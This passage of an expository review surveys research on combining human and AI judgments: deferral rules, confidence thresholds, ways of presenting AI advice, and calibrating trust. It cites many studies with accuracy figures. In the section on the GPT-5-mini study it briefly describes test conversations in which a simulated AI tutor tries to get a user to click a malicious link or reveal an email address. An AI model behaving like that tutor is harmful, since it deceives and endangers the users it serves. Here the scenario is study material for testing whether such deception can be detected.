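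In one test, the system sorted small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and horses. The researchers simulated a typical human annotator by drawing from real people's labels, and this annotator was right 95.2% of the time. Joint training reached 96.3%, with the AI deciding about half the images and getting 99.2% of those right. Estimating the two chances separately reached 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone. The advantage of joint training was larger when data were scarce. In a related test with 2,000 training images and an artificial expert, joint training scored 70.1%, against 62.3% for separate estimates.

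A rule that improves accuracy can also make decisions less fair. Mozannar and Sontag also simulated a moderator checking tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The AI alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the two error rates. The gap was 0.03 for the simulated moderator, but it rose to 0.449 when the system chose between the moderator and the AI by comparing separate estimates. Designers should therefore check the whole system's errors for each group it affects.

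Later work has tried to make handovers safer and less frequent. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added a measure of the AI's uncertainty to learning to defer. Their system matched ordinary learning to defer at detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.96, but it passed only 36% of patients to a human expert instead of 69%.

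Much of the newest research concerns systems with several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that minimising Mozannar and Sontag's loss, or the versions that extend it, may not find a perfect AI and handover rule even when they exist among the models a designer is considering. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) looks for alternatives to the extra-output approach. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies systems that keep learning while the experts vary, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lets the advice depend on which expert gets the case. Other recent methods handle missing expert answers or control how much work each expert receives.

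A hospital that buys a diagnostic AI usually can't retrain it, so it needs a rule that works without changing the AI. CoDoC, a medical imaging system that Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues published in 2023, uses such a rule to decide, from the AI's confidence score, whether to accept the AI's reading or leave the case to a clinician. The designer has to fit the rule to past cases that include the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.

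*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging* describes a system that divides work similarly. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage of liver scarring, while the AI was better at the early stages. Using each where it was stronger reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

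In learning to defer, the system hands some cases to the person, who decides them alone and has no say in the others. An AI advisor can use the same rule to recommend whom to rely on, but the person may ignore the recommendation.

### Learning from each new result

A fixed rule becomes outdated when the AI or the people change. In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) propose a rule that updates after every decision. A *contextual bandit* is an algorithm that chooses one of several options based on the details of a situation, then uses the result to adjust its future choices. Here the details include the facts of the case, the AI's opinion, the team's decision before it takes effect and, in some of the data, the person's initial opinion. The algorithm estimates the best answer, then marks each opinion as trusted if it matches that answer and distrusted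 if it does not.

To measure how well a team has placed its trust, Henrique and Santos use regret, the reward it has lost through its choices:

distance = total reward from the best possible answers − total reward the team earned

A distance of zero would mean the team's trust had been perfect. But the measure also counts cases where the person and the AI were both wrong, which no choice of whom to trust could have corrected. In the earlier example, where a person with advice got about 75 of 100 cases right, the distance would be about 25, although 6 of those errors were unavoidable.

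The researchers ran three bandit algorithms on data from earlier experiments about speed dating, the risk of released defendants breaking their release terms, and growths in the bowel. They report that rewards rose by 10% to 38% but do not give the baseline. In their main results, the best algorithm for each dataset earned 7% to 38% more than the AI alone and 14% to 51% more than the original teams of people and AI.

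These gains probably overstate what the method would achieve in practice. In the bowel study, 21 specialists diagnosed growths from 504 videos. Each right diagnosis earned one point and each wrong one lost a point, so the rewards imply accuracies of 80% for the specialists alone, 85% for the specialists with the AI, 87% for the AI alone and 96% for the best algorithm. The data contained 8,619 diagnoses, so each growth appeared about 17 times on average. An algorithm that has learned the outcome for one specialist may partly recognise the same growth when another specialist diagnoses it, which it couldn't do with a new patient's growth in a clinic.

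The algorithm is also a third source of predictions, because it can reject both opinions and, for the defendants, supply its own estimate of the risk. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better predictions, not from better choices about whom to trust. No one algorithm was best on all three datasets, and one algorithm was right only 40% of the time on the dating data. All the results come from past decisions, so nobody has seen whether people would follow the recommendations. The method also assumes that the right answer is available immediately after each decision.

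### A threshold that worked for checking facts

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind shows how well a simple threshold can work under good conditions. They had an AI with a search engine judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model was accurate. They measured the AI's confidence by how much its 50 verdicts on each sentence agreed. A group of 475 people also checked the sentences without AI help, with an average of 5.5 per sentence.

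The AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual people 75.1% and a majority vote of the people 80.6%. When the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the system used the majority vote instead. This applied to 280 sentences, on which the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, significantly better than the AI alone.

The gain from any rule that replaces some of the AI's answers is easy to calculate:

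gain = share of cases handed over × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

Here the gain is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they measured accuracy on, so the true gain is probably a little smaller. The rule also beat the AI with thresholds across a range up to 74%, so the result is unlikely to be luck.

People can also have the AI's help on the cases they receive. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help on sentences where the AI was unsure. Only showing the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved people's overall accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, it did not reduce accuracy, which was 64.0% compared with 61.5% without help. Showing the verdict with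 the AI's reasoning helped more when the AI was right, but made people less accurate when it was wrong.

In a larger round, people with the search results and quotations judged the low-confidence sentences, and the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, and combining unaided people with the AI gave 90.3% accuracy. The search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output made people less accurate. The threshold and the kind of help need checking again once people improve.

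### A broader test with GPT-5-mini

Xu and colleagues tried the same approach on a much wider range of tasks. Their 1,886 items came from nine sources and included reading comprehension, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence. The researchers recruited 424 people and collected three to five answers per item.

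GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of one set of factual questions right, which left almost no room for people to help, so the researchers dropped that set. They used 634 of the remaining items to recalibrate both parties' confidence and choose thresholds, and the other 952 to test the rules. They tried four:

- a threshold on the AI's confidence
- the two-threshold rule
- a threshold combined with a comparison, which chose people only if the AI was below the threshold and no more confident than they were
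- the comparison rule alone, tested only on a small set of items where the AI was least confident

On the 952 items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. The two-threshold and combined rules both reached 69.3%, and the single-threshold rule reached 69.2%. The best result was 0.4 points above the AI alone, or about four more right answers.

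The study was too small to show whether a gain of 0.4 points was real. Its statistical power was 5.4%, so it would detect a true effect of that size only about one time in 20, barely more often than it would find an effect that did not exist. The researchers had planned for a larger gain, like the one in the fact-checking study. Their result suggests that any gain from these rules was small, but it doesn't prove that combining people and AI is useless on these tasks.

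A comparison of the two studies shows the main reason. All the figures for people are majority votes without AI help.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI, all cases | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People, all cases | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI, where it was least confident | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People, on the same cases | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Best combination, all cases | 89.3% | 69.3% |

When the AI's confidence was low, people were clearly more accurate than the AI in the fact-checking study but no more accurate in the GPT-5-mini study, where items that were hard for the AI were usually hard for people too. Before building anything more complicated, a designer can use a few hundred past cases to check whether people are more accurate than the AI where its confidence is lowest. If they aren't, a threshold on the AI's confidence will not help.

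People could still have corrected the AI in some cases, but its confidence did not help identify them. On the three sets of deceptive conversations, GPT-5-mini's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is no better than chance, and recalibration cannot fix this. The rules used the AI's answer for 93% to 99% of items.

The comparison rule did somewhat better on the 122 test items where the AI was least confident, and it beat both the people and the AI when it used the votes of unaided people. The combined rule got 41.8% of these items right, compared with 37.7% for the AI, a difference of only five items. Choosing correctly between the people and the AI every time would have given 53.3%.

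Xu and colleagues also tried helping people on these items by showing them the AI's two likeliest answers, with explanations. This raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, with most of the gain on items the AI had answered correctly. Another method broke each question into smaller ones and gave people only those on which the AI's confidence was low. It helped with questions that required several facts, but failed completely on deception. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. The method produced ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Neither kind of help raised accuracy on the full test above 69.3%.

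The mistakes did follow patterns that a better rule might use. In the conversations with the tutor, people noticed attempts at social manipulation, such as coaxing a user to reveal a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats such as suspicious links. Shi and colleagues later tested a rule based on such patterns, in which a language model read each item and chose whom to rely on. This rule caught more of the AI's errors than one based on how often the AI's repeated answers agreed, but it also replaced more of the AI's right answers with wrong ones.

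## Presenting advice so that reliance follows the rule

A rule for whom to rely on helps only if people follow it, and people who get advice from an AI are free to ignore the rule. The designer decides what people see, when they see it and whether they have to give their own answer first. Each choice can push people towards the AI's answer or their own, and the aim is to push them towards whichever the rule favours in each case.

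### Three ways to deliver the comparison rule

In the second phase of their 2023 study, Ma and colleagues tried three designs that used their estimates of each person's correctness likelihood. Suppose the AI says that someone earns more than $50,000, with 65% confidence, and the software gives the participant a 75% chance of being right about the same profile. The comparison rule favours the participant, and each design acts on this differently:

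- *Direct display* shows the two figures on gauges, under a sentence saying that the participant might be more likely to be right. The AI's recommendation appears as well.
- *Adaptive workflow* asks the participant to answer first and only then shows the recommendation.
- *Adaptive recommendation* hides the recommendation but still shows an explanation of how the features of the profile influenced the AI's prediction.

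If the AI's probability of being right were higher than the person's, direct display would show this, and the other two designs would show the AI's recommendation immediately. Those two designs spare people from interpreting probabilities. They use *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Anchoring causes over-reliance when the AI is wrong, but it is useful when the AI is more likely than the person to be right.

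The experiment had 289 valid participants, all US residents with at least a bachelor's degree. They judged 20 profiles alone, edited the rules that the software had inferred from their answers, and then judged 20 more in one of five conditions. The AI was right on 70% of the second batch.

| Condition | Participants | Accuracy | p-value against AI confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 59 | 72.1% | |
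| Recommendation with AI confidence only | 59 | 72.0% | |
| Direct display | 59 | 75.8% | 0.078 |
| Adaptive workflow | 56 | 76.7% | 0.027 |
| Adaptive recommendation | 56 | 75.4% | 0.078 |

Only adaptive workflow did significantly better than showing the AI's confidence, by the usual standard of p < 0.05. All three designs had higher average accuracy than both the AI and unaided people, which is called complementary performance, but the researchers report no significance test against the unaided group. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads puts adaptive workflow's lead over that group at 4.6 percentage points (95% interval about 1 to 8), or roughly one more right answer in 20.

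### Where the gain came from

People in the new conditions agreed with wrong advice less often than people who saw only the AI's confidence. The reduction was significant for adaptive workflow and adaptive recommendation, but not quite significant for direct display (p = 0.07). When the advice was right, agreement did not differ significantly. Unaided people already gave the AI's answer in 80% of those cases, so there was less room for the advice to increase agreement.

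That 80% makes it possible to estimate how much the designs could have improved accuracy. Unaided people and the AI were both right on about 56% of cases (80% of 70%). Only the person was right on another 16%, and only the AI on 14%. Perfect choices between them would have given about 86% accuracy. But in the first phase of the study, the software's estimates had identified the right party in only 76.4% of such disagreements. Someone who always followed them would have reached about 79%.

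Adaptive workflow took people from 72.1% to 76.7%, around two-thirds of the way to that 79%. On these figures, a more persuasive screen could have added only 2 or 3 points, and most of the remaining improvement would have had to come from better estimates.

The experiment doesn't show how much the estimates of human ability contributed. Following a simple 70% threshold on the AI's confidence would have given about 76% by the same calculation. No group used the new screens with that threshold or had to answer first on every case. Some of the gain may therefore have come from making people think for themselves, regardless of which cases the software chose.

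Direct display and adaptive workflow also worked better than showing only the AI's confidence when the AI was confident and wrong, the case in which its confidence misleads people most. The second batch contained only two such profiles, so this result could depend on quirks of those two.

### What the three designs cost

A quarter of the people who saw both likelihoods (15 of 59) said they ignored them, and 14 doubted that software could estimate their ability. One said the AI did not know them. Another 19 chose the answer with the higher likelihood, while nine looked at the likelihoods only when the AI disagreed with them. Five became less sure of themselves when their own likelihood was low, which would be harmful if the estimate was wrong.

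Hiding the recommendation made people sceptical of the AI. They had to decide alone so often that some kept doing so even when advice appeared. On the six profiles where the AI was right but not confident, they were significantly less accurate than people who saw the AI's confidence on every case, partly because a hidden recommendation couldn't correct their mistakes.

Participants found direct display and adaptive workflow significantly more complex than a screen showing the AI's confidence, but their ratings of trust, satisfaction and autonomy did not differ significantly between the designs. Adaptive workflow can also falsely reassure people, because someone who answers first and then sees the AI agree will feel surer even if both made the same mistake.

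### Making people think first

An older technique is to ask people for an answer before showing them the advice. It is one of several *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt quick, habitual decisions so that people examine the problem. Doctors had used others, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, before Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the idea on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

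Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
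|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, with no significant difference between the three versions. But people with no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong, and forcing did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the figures imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67% as people became more cautious about good advice as well as bad.

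Forcing also made the system feel more complex, and when the AI was wrong, people tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. People who enjoy effortful thinking got the whole task right (the ingredient and its replacement) 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without when the AI was wrong. For people who enjoy it less, the rise from 3% without forcing to 6% with it was not significant, but both groups got better at spotting the ingredient.

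Forcing people to think on every case makes sense only if they are usually the better judge. Later designs force it only on some cases. Adaptive workflow does so when the person is more likely to be right, and a policy described below beat the answer-first method in a direct comparison.

### Giving doubtful advice more time

Another early approach controlled how long people had to look at each case. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, reasoned that people stay anchored to an AI's answer partly because moving away from it takes time. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, and reversed some of the AI's correct predictions. People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

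A second experiment, with 479 people, tested different ways of dividing time between cases. One group got 25 seconds for a case when the AI's confidence was below 75% and 10 seconds otherwise. Another group had the same timing and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. Two comparison groups had the same average time per case, but one got a constant time and the other got the long and short times at random.

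When the AI was wrong and unsure, people who knew the reason for the timing were right 43.8% of the time, compared with 36.2% to 37.5% in the other three groups with an AI. People with no AI were right on 61.8% of the same cases, so even the best group with an AI lost much of the accuracy its members could have contributed. Accuracy over all cases was between 61% and 62% in every group.

Varying the time without explaining why seems to have made people trust the AI less. When the AI was confident, people in that group agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the two comparison groups. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that spending more time on the AI's weakest predictions made it look worse than it was. Designers who vary the time should explain why. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra time from that of the low-confidence label, because no group saw the label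 with constant timing.

The researchers had proved that their schedule was the best possible, assuming that extra time helps when the AI is unsure and hurts when it is confident. The schedule is therefore another form of the threshold rule and, like that rule, doesn't account for people's own ability.

### Changing the explanation

An explanation could help people notice when an AI has gone wrong, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) describes an attempt to get the benefit without the harm by varying the explanation according to the AI's confidence. In the experiments, 1,626 users judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT).

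The adaptive version highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer, and when the AI was unsure, it also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. This lowered people's agreement with the AI on low-confidence cases, but neither this version nor any other explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the AI's confidence. One-sided explanations tended to help people when the AI was right and mislead them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

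The choice of threshold helps explain why extra doubt achieved so little. The researchers called the less confident half of the review cases "low confidence", but the AI was right on 18 of those 25 cases, so doubting it would help only people who could tell which seven were wrong. Some participants had also set their own thresholds. In a sample of written comments, 90 participants mentioned using the AI's confidence, and 27% of them described a cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%, below which they tended to distrust it.

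Those explanations were highlighted words or short arguments written by experts. Language models can now write a full argument for each answer, and Cohen and colleagues tested in 2026 whether such arguments help. In their first study, described earlier, adding an explanation to the AI's answer raised people's confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while accuracy fell from 49.8% to 48.8%. Two more studies compared types of support on visual puzzles and LSAT questions. Each group had 20 students, who answered ten questions chosen so that the AI got six right.

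| What people saw | Visual puzzles | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | Not tested |
| AI's answer with a language model's explanation | Between 53.5% and 60.5% | 72.5% |
| AI's answer with an expert's explanation | Not tested | 55.5% |
| AI's answer with a probability for each option | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| AI's answer only | Between 53.5% and 60.5% | 48.5% |

On the visual puzzles, every kind of AI help was much better than none, but no kind was significantly better than the AI's answer alone. People who saw the language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of its errors, while people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.055 across all the groups with AI help).

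On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations clearly worked best, and the students who saw them were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. They accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers, against 62.5% for students who saw only the answer. They also corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, against 27.5%, though this still left more than half uncorrected. Designers want both rates to improve, which cognitive forcing had not achieved.

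The kind of evidence may explain the contrast. Readers can check a written argument about a logic question against the text on the same page, but turning a verbal description of a pattern back into shapes takes effort. The probabilities were also more informative on the puzzles, where they were often spread over several options, so people could see that the AI was unsure. On the LSAT questions, the model often gave wrong answers a probability close to 100%. The two studies also used different models, so comparing them cannot isolate any one cause.

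Explanations in words don't always help with verbal tasks either. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people less accurate when the verdict was wrong. Readers can check a logical argument by following it, but they need outside evidence to check a fact. A sensible first guess for a new task is to show whatever lets people check the answer themselves. Designers can then test that guess by measuring the effect separately for right and wrong advice.

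Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers to the visual puzzles would have been if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the second, and kept the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5%, which suggests that the students could have made better use of the probabilities they were shown. The researchers calculated this afterwards from the same students' answers, so the rule still needs testing on new people.

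### Letting software decide when to advise

Software can withhold advice that is unlikely to help, instead of changing how the advice looks. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested this with 1,096 people and included the comparisons that the income experiment lacked. For each of 50 criminal defendants, participants first estimated the risk that the defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. A program then used the case, the participant's answer and a separate algorithm's risk estimate to decide whether to show that estimate.

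This program had learned from 6,250 predictions by 250 earlier participants. For each prediction, the researchers had recorded whether the algorithm's estimate was closer to the truth than the person's, so the program learned to predict when the algorithm would be more accurate. This is the comparison rule applied to advice. The program needed no history for the new user because it used only that person's answer to the case.

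In the table, the correct choice was to show the algorithm's estimate when the algorithm was more accurate and to withhold it otherwise. The average score is 1 minus the Brier score of people's final risk estimates, so higher is better.

| When people saw the estimate | Policy made the right choice | Average score | Estimate adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.755 | 68% |
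| Always | 42.0% | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the program chose | 74.1% | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it was more accurate, judged with hindsight | 100% | 0.825 | 72% |

The program showed the estimate in 37% of cases, and the people it advised did significantly better than those who always saw the estimate. On this measure they were about as accurate as the algorithm, which scored 0.801, and on another they did slightly better than it. People made worse predictions when the estimate was withheld at random than when it was always shown, so the choice of cases mattered. The hindsight result shows how much further a better program might improve predictions.

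People also took rarer advice more seriously. The random group and the group that always saw the estimate received it on comparable cases, but the random group adopted the estimate unchanged more than twice as often. Within the random group, people who happened to see less advice followed it more (a correlation of −0.23). Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, though they caution that other differences between the groups might contribute.

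This seems to contradict the income experiment, where hiding recommendations made people sceptical. The order of events may explain the difference. In the defendant study, people had already answered, so they could move on when no advice appeared. In the income study, people saw an explanation without its conclusion and had to decide alone, which could easily become a habit. If so, a designer who wants to withhold advice should ask people for their own answer first.

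Constant advice also changed how people judged cases before they saw the advice. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting zero themselves. Unaided people predicted zero 10.5% of the time and were more accurate than usual when they did. People with selective advice kept this strength, predicting zero 11.0% of the time.

Selective advice improved the average score, but it reduced one kind of mistake and increased another. If a predicted risk above 30% counts as high, people given selective advice wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high-risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they also rated 51% of the defendants who broke their terms as low-risk, up from 42%. A court might not accept that trade-off. The program had learned to reduce prediction errors without any information about which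 mistakes matter more.

*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) presents TeamRules, an algorithm that advises only when one of its rules covers the case and the person has at least a 50% chance of accepting the advice. It also accounts for the burden of resolving disagreements. This spares busy experts from advice that is unlikely to change their minds. The drawback is that an overconfident person, who rejects most advice, would get the least help from the system.

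### Learning which help each person needs

Besides showing or withholding an AI's answer, a system can offer other forms of help. A radiologist might do better with a senior colleague's opinion on one scan and a model's prediction on the next. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built a tool called Modiste that learns which form of help suits a new user while that person works.

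Modiste starts with an estimated 50% chance of error under every form of help. After each answer, it updates its estimates and uses them to choose the help for the next case. One version finds the most similar cases the person has already answered and averages the errors under each form of help. If someone got three of ten similar biology questions wrong alone and one of ten wrong with a language model's answer, this version would usually show the model's answer. It adds a bonus for options it has tried less, so that a few early mistakes don't rule out an option permanently.

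Bhatt and colleagues tested the tool in simulations and with 80 people. In one task, people named animals in pictures, some of which the researchers had corrupted. The model's prediction was a good guide for deer and cats, but the consensus of other people was better for horses and frogs. In the other task, people answered questions on four subjects, from computer science to American foreign policy, with or without a language model's answer. In the simulations, personal policies did better than a single policy for everyone when people had certain patterns of strengths and weaknesses. When personalising brought no benefit, the tool matched the best single form of help. The experiments with people broadly supported these findings.

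The method needs no past data on the user, but it needs the right answer after every case. When that answer takes months to arrive, a designer can learn a policy from existing records instead. Buçinca and other colleagues later took this approach in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Reinforcement learning finds the actions that earn the most reward over time, and offline reinforcement learning does this from past interactions, without experimenting on new users.

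The researchers trained some policies to make decisions more accurate and others to improve people's own skill at the task. People helped by the accuracy policies made significantly more accurate decisions than people with any other kind of AI support tested. The two goals can conflict, because showing the answer may be best for the current case, but withholding it gives the person practice. The designer therefore has to decide which goal to reward before training begins.

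### Telling people about the AI's limits

A much simpler measure is to explain an AI's weaknesses before people start using it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this on a representative sample of 418 people in the United Kingdom, who rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, participants saw the AI's melanoma score, a score for how familiar this kind of image was to the AI, and a map of the areas that had influenced its assessment.

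The five introductions differed in their examples. Four groups saw no examples, two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same.

Showing examples of confident rather than unconfident predictions made no significant difference. The warning about distorted photographs affected people's ratings of individual predictions, compared with no examples, but not consistently across the analyses. It had no reliable effect on their trust in the system as a whole. People's ratings also came no closer to the AI's actual performance as they went through the 15 lesions, but they had little to learn from because they never found out the true diagnoses.

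Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people see matter more than the introduction. Participants saw one of five sets of lesions. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between their ratings of individual predictions and the AI's performance, and the introduction accounted for about 3%. Part of the set's larger effect comes from how the gap is measured. Someone who gives every prediction a trust rating of 70% has a gap of 10 points on a set where the AI is right 80% of the time and 20 points on a set where it is right half the time, even if they noticed no difference in accuracy. In the ratings themselves, the set accounted for 6% of the variation and the introduction for 5%.

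The participants rated predictions but did not make diagnoses, so the warning might have influenced decisions in ways the ratings didn't capture. They also couldn't tell from the warning which predictions to doubt, since all 15 photographs could have been vulnerable to the same distortions. A warning about a recognisable kind of case, such as blurred photographs, would be closer to what the comparison rule requires.

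### Choosing among the levers

Several of these methods respond only to the AI's confidence or treat every case alike. For those methods, the middle columns describe what happens when either the person or the AI is more likely to be right, whether or not the software detects which.

| Lever | When the AI is likelier to be right | When the person is likelier to be right | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
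| Show both likelihoods | Tells people that the AI's figure is higher | Tells people that their own figure is higher | A quarter of people ignored it, and a low figure can discourage someone who is right |
| Ask first only where the person is likelier to be right | Shows the recommendation at once, so anchoring helps | Gets an independent answer before the advice appears | Feels more complex, and agreement reassures people when both are wrong |
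| Hide the recommendation but keep the explanation | Shows both | Leaves the person to decide | People get used to ignoring the AI and lose some of its right answers |
| Force thinking on every case | Makes people reject more good advice | Reduces agreement with bad advice | The two effects cancel out, and people dislike the effort |
| Give more time when the AI is unsure | Keeps people close to the advice if the AI is also confident | Helps people move away from the advice if the AI is also unsure | Unexplained timing seems to breed distrust, and overall accuracy did not rise |
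| Argue both sides when the AI is unsure | Supports the advice if the AI is also confident | Lowers agreement if the AI is also unsure | People doubt more without knowing which answers are wrong |
| Add a language model's explanation | Raised acceptance of right answers to logic questions | Raised correction of wrong answers to logic questions | Did not help with visual puzzles, and over half of the errors on logic questions still got through |
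| Advise only when it is likely to help | Shows the advice after the person's first answer | Stays silent | Needs past decisions with known outcomes, and can exchange one kind of mistake for another |
| Choose the form of help for each person | Shows the AI's answer | Shows nothing, or another kind of help | Needs either quick feedback or records of earlier users |
| Explain the AI's limits beforehand | Can lower trust in advice that deserves it | Gives little help in spotting the case | The effect on ratings was small and inconsistent |

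## Adjusting to how much the person trusts the AI at the moment

Even when a rule clearly favours the AI on a case, people who trust it less need more persuasion to follow its advice. Someone who has just seen the AI make two mistakes may reject good advice that a more trusting colleague would readily accept. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured this difference among doctors diagnosing written cases with an AI's help. When the AI disagreed with them, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher. A screen that corrects one of these tendencies could easily make the other worse.

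### How trust changes with experience

Trust can fall quickly and recover slowly. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that as few as five confident but wrong answers lowered people's trust over many later interactions, which made the AI less useful to them. When the AI was overconfident on only one type of question, people lost trust in it mainly on that type.

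Feedback on results can also make people overreact. In an exploratory analysis, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that trust generally rose as people watched an AI perform well. But trust fell after they had trusted the AI and it did worse than they would have done, and their next prediction tended to be less accurate. An AI that is better than a person on average will still do worse in some cases, so abandoning it after one of them is usually a mistake.

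Without feedback, people may not adjust their trust in response to errors at all. In four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people had repeated conversations with an AI model and learned how far to rely on it only when they found out the right answers. When they didn't, a model that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Trust can even recover while errors continue. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people's ratings of a robot that helps with bathing fell when it first made mistakes, then returned almost to their original level although the mistakes continued. The researchers could not identify the cause, but people may have thought the mistakes were minor.

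Distrust can also spread to systems that don't deserve it. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people supervised four drones that identified targets. In one version, one drone was right 70% of the time and the other three were always right. Even people who could see each drone's performance trusted the three perfect ones less, and checked them more often, than people whose four drones were all perfect.

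People don't necessarily trust an AI more after seeing it catch errors. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned their courses with a simulated academic advisor. The advisor's mistakes lowered trust in the advisor, even though every final schedule was correct, but seeing an AI correct those mistakes did not raise trust in the AI. For all these reasons, a designer can't assume that experience alone will bring trust to the right level.

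### Inferring misplaced trust from behaviour

Software can't observe trust directly, but it can see whether people use the AI. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, combined this with the comparison rule. They assumed, as the early automation research suggests, that people hand over a task when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in themselves. This gives two definitions:

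over-trust = (trust > self-confidence) and (person's chance of success > AI's chance)

under-trust = (trust < self-confidence) and (person's chance of success < AI's chance)

The person's choice shows which way the first inequality goes, so the software only has to estimate the second. If it finds a mismatch, it prompts the person to think again.

The researchers tested this with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, people could inspect the road image themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time until a thunderstorm began, when its accuracy dropped to 50%. An on-screen indicator showed the drop. People who inspected the images themselves during the storm were right about 86% of the time. The software gave a cue when someone chose automatic inspection and had also chosen it at at least one of the previous two checkpoints.

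Of the 194 people who took part, 78 flew off the route and ran out of time, which left 116 for the analysis.

| Cue | Inspections by hand during the storm | Accuracy during the storm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 37% | 62% |
| Message: "This choice might not be a good idea" | 63% | 72% |

People with no cue kept using the drone almost as much as before, despite the storm and the indicator. Only the message made people inspect by hand significantly more often than people with no cue. It also made them better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them (d′ of 0.92, compared with 0.38). Accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the five groups.

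The gain in accuracy is about what the extra manual work would produce. Someone who is right on 86% of manual inspections and 50% of automatic ones, and who does 63% of inspections by hand, would be right about 73% of the time. Doing every inspection by hand would have given 86%, so even the best cue corrected only part of the over-trust.

Okamura's dissertation, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (2020), reports two further experiments with written cues. In one, 70 people inspected 24 checkpoints while the weather changed twice. The table shows the share of inspections they did by hand in each of the three weather periods.

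| Weather | No cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | 23%, 28%, 26% | 19%, 50%, 22% |
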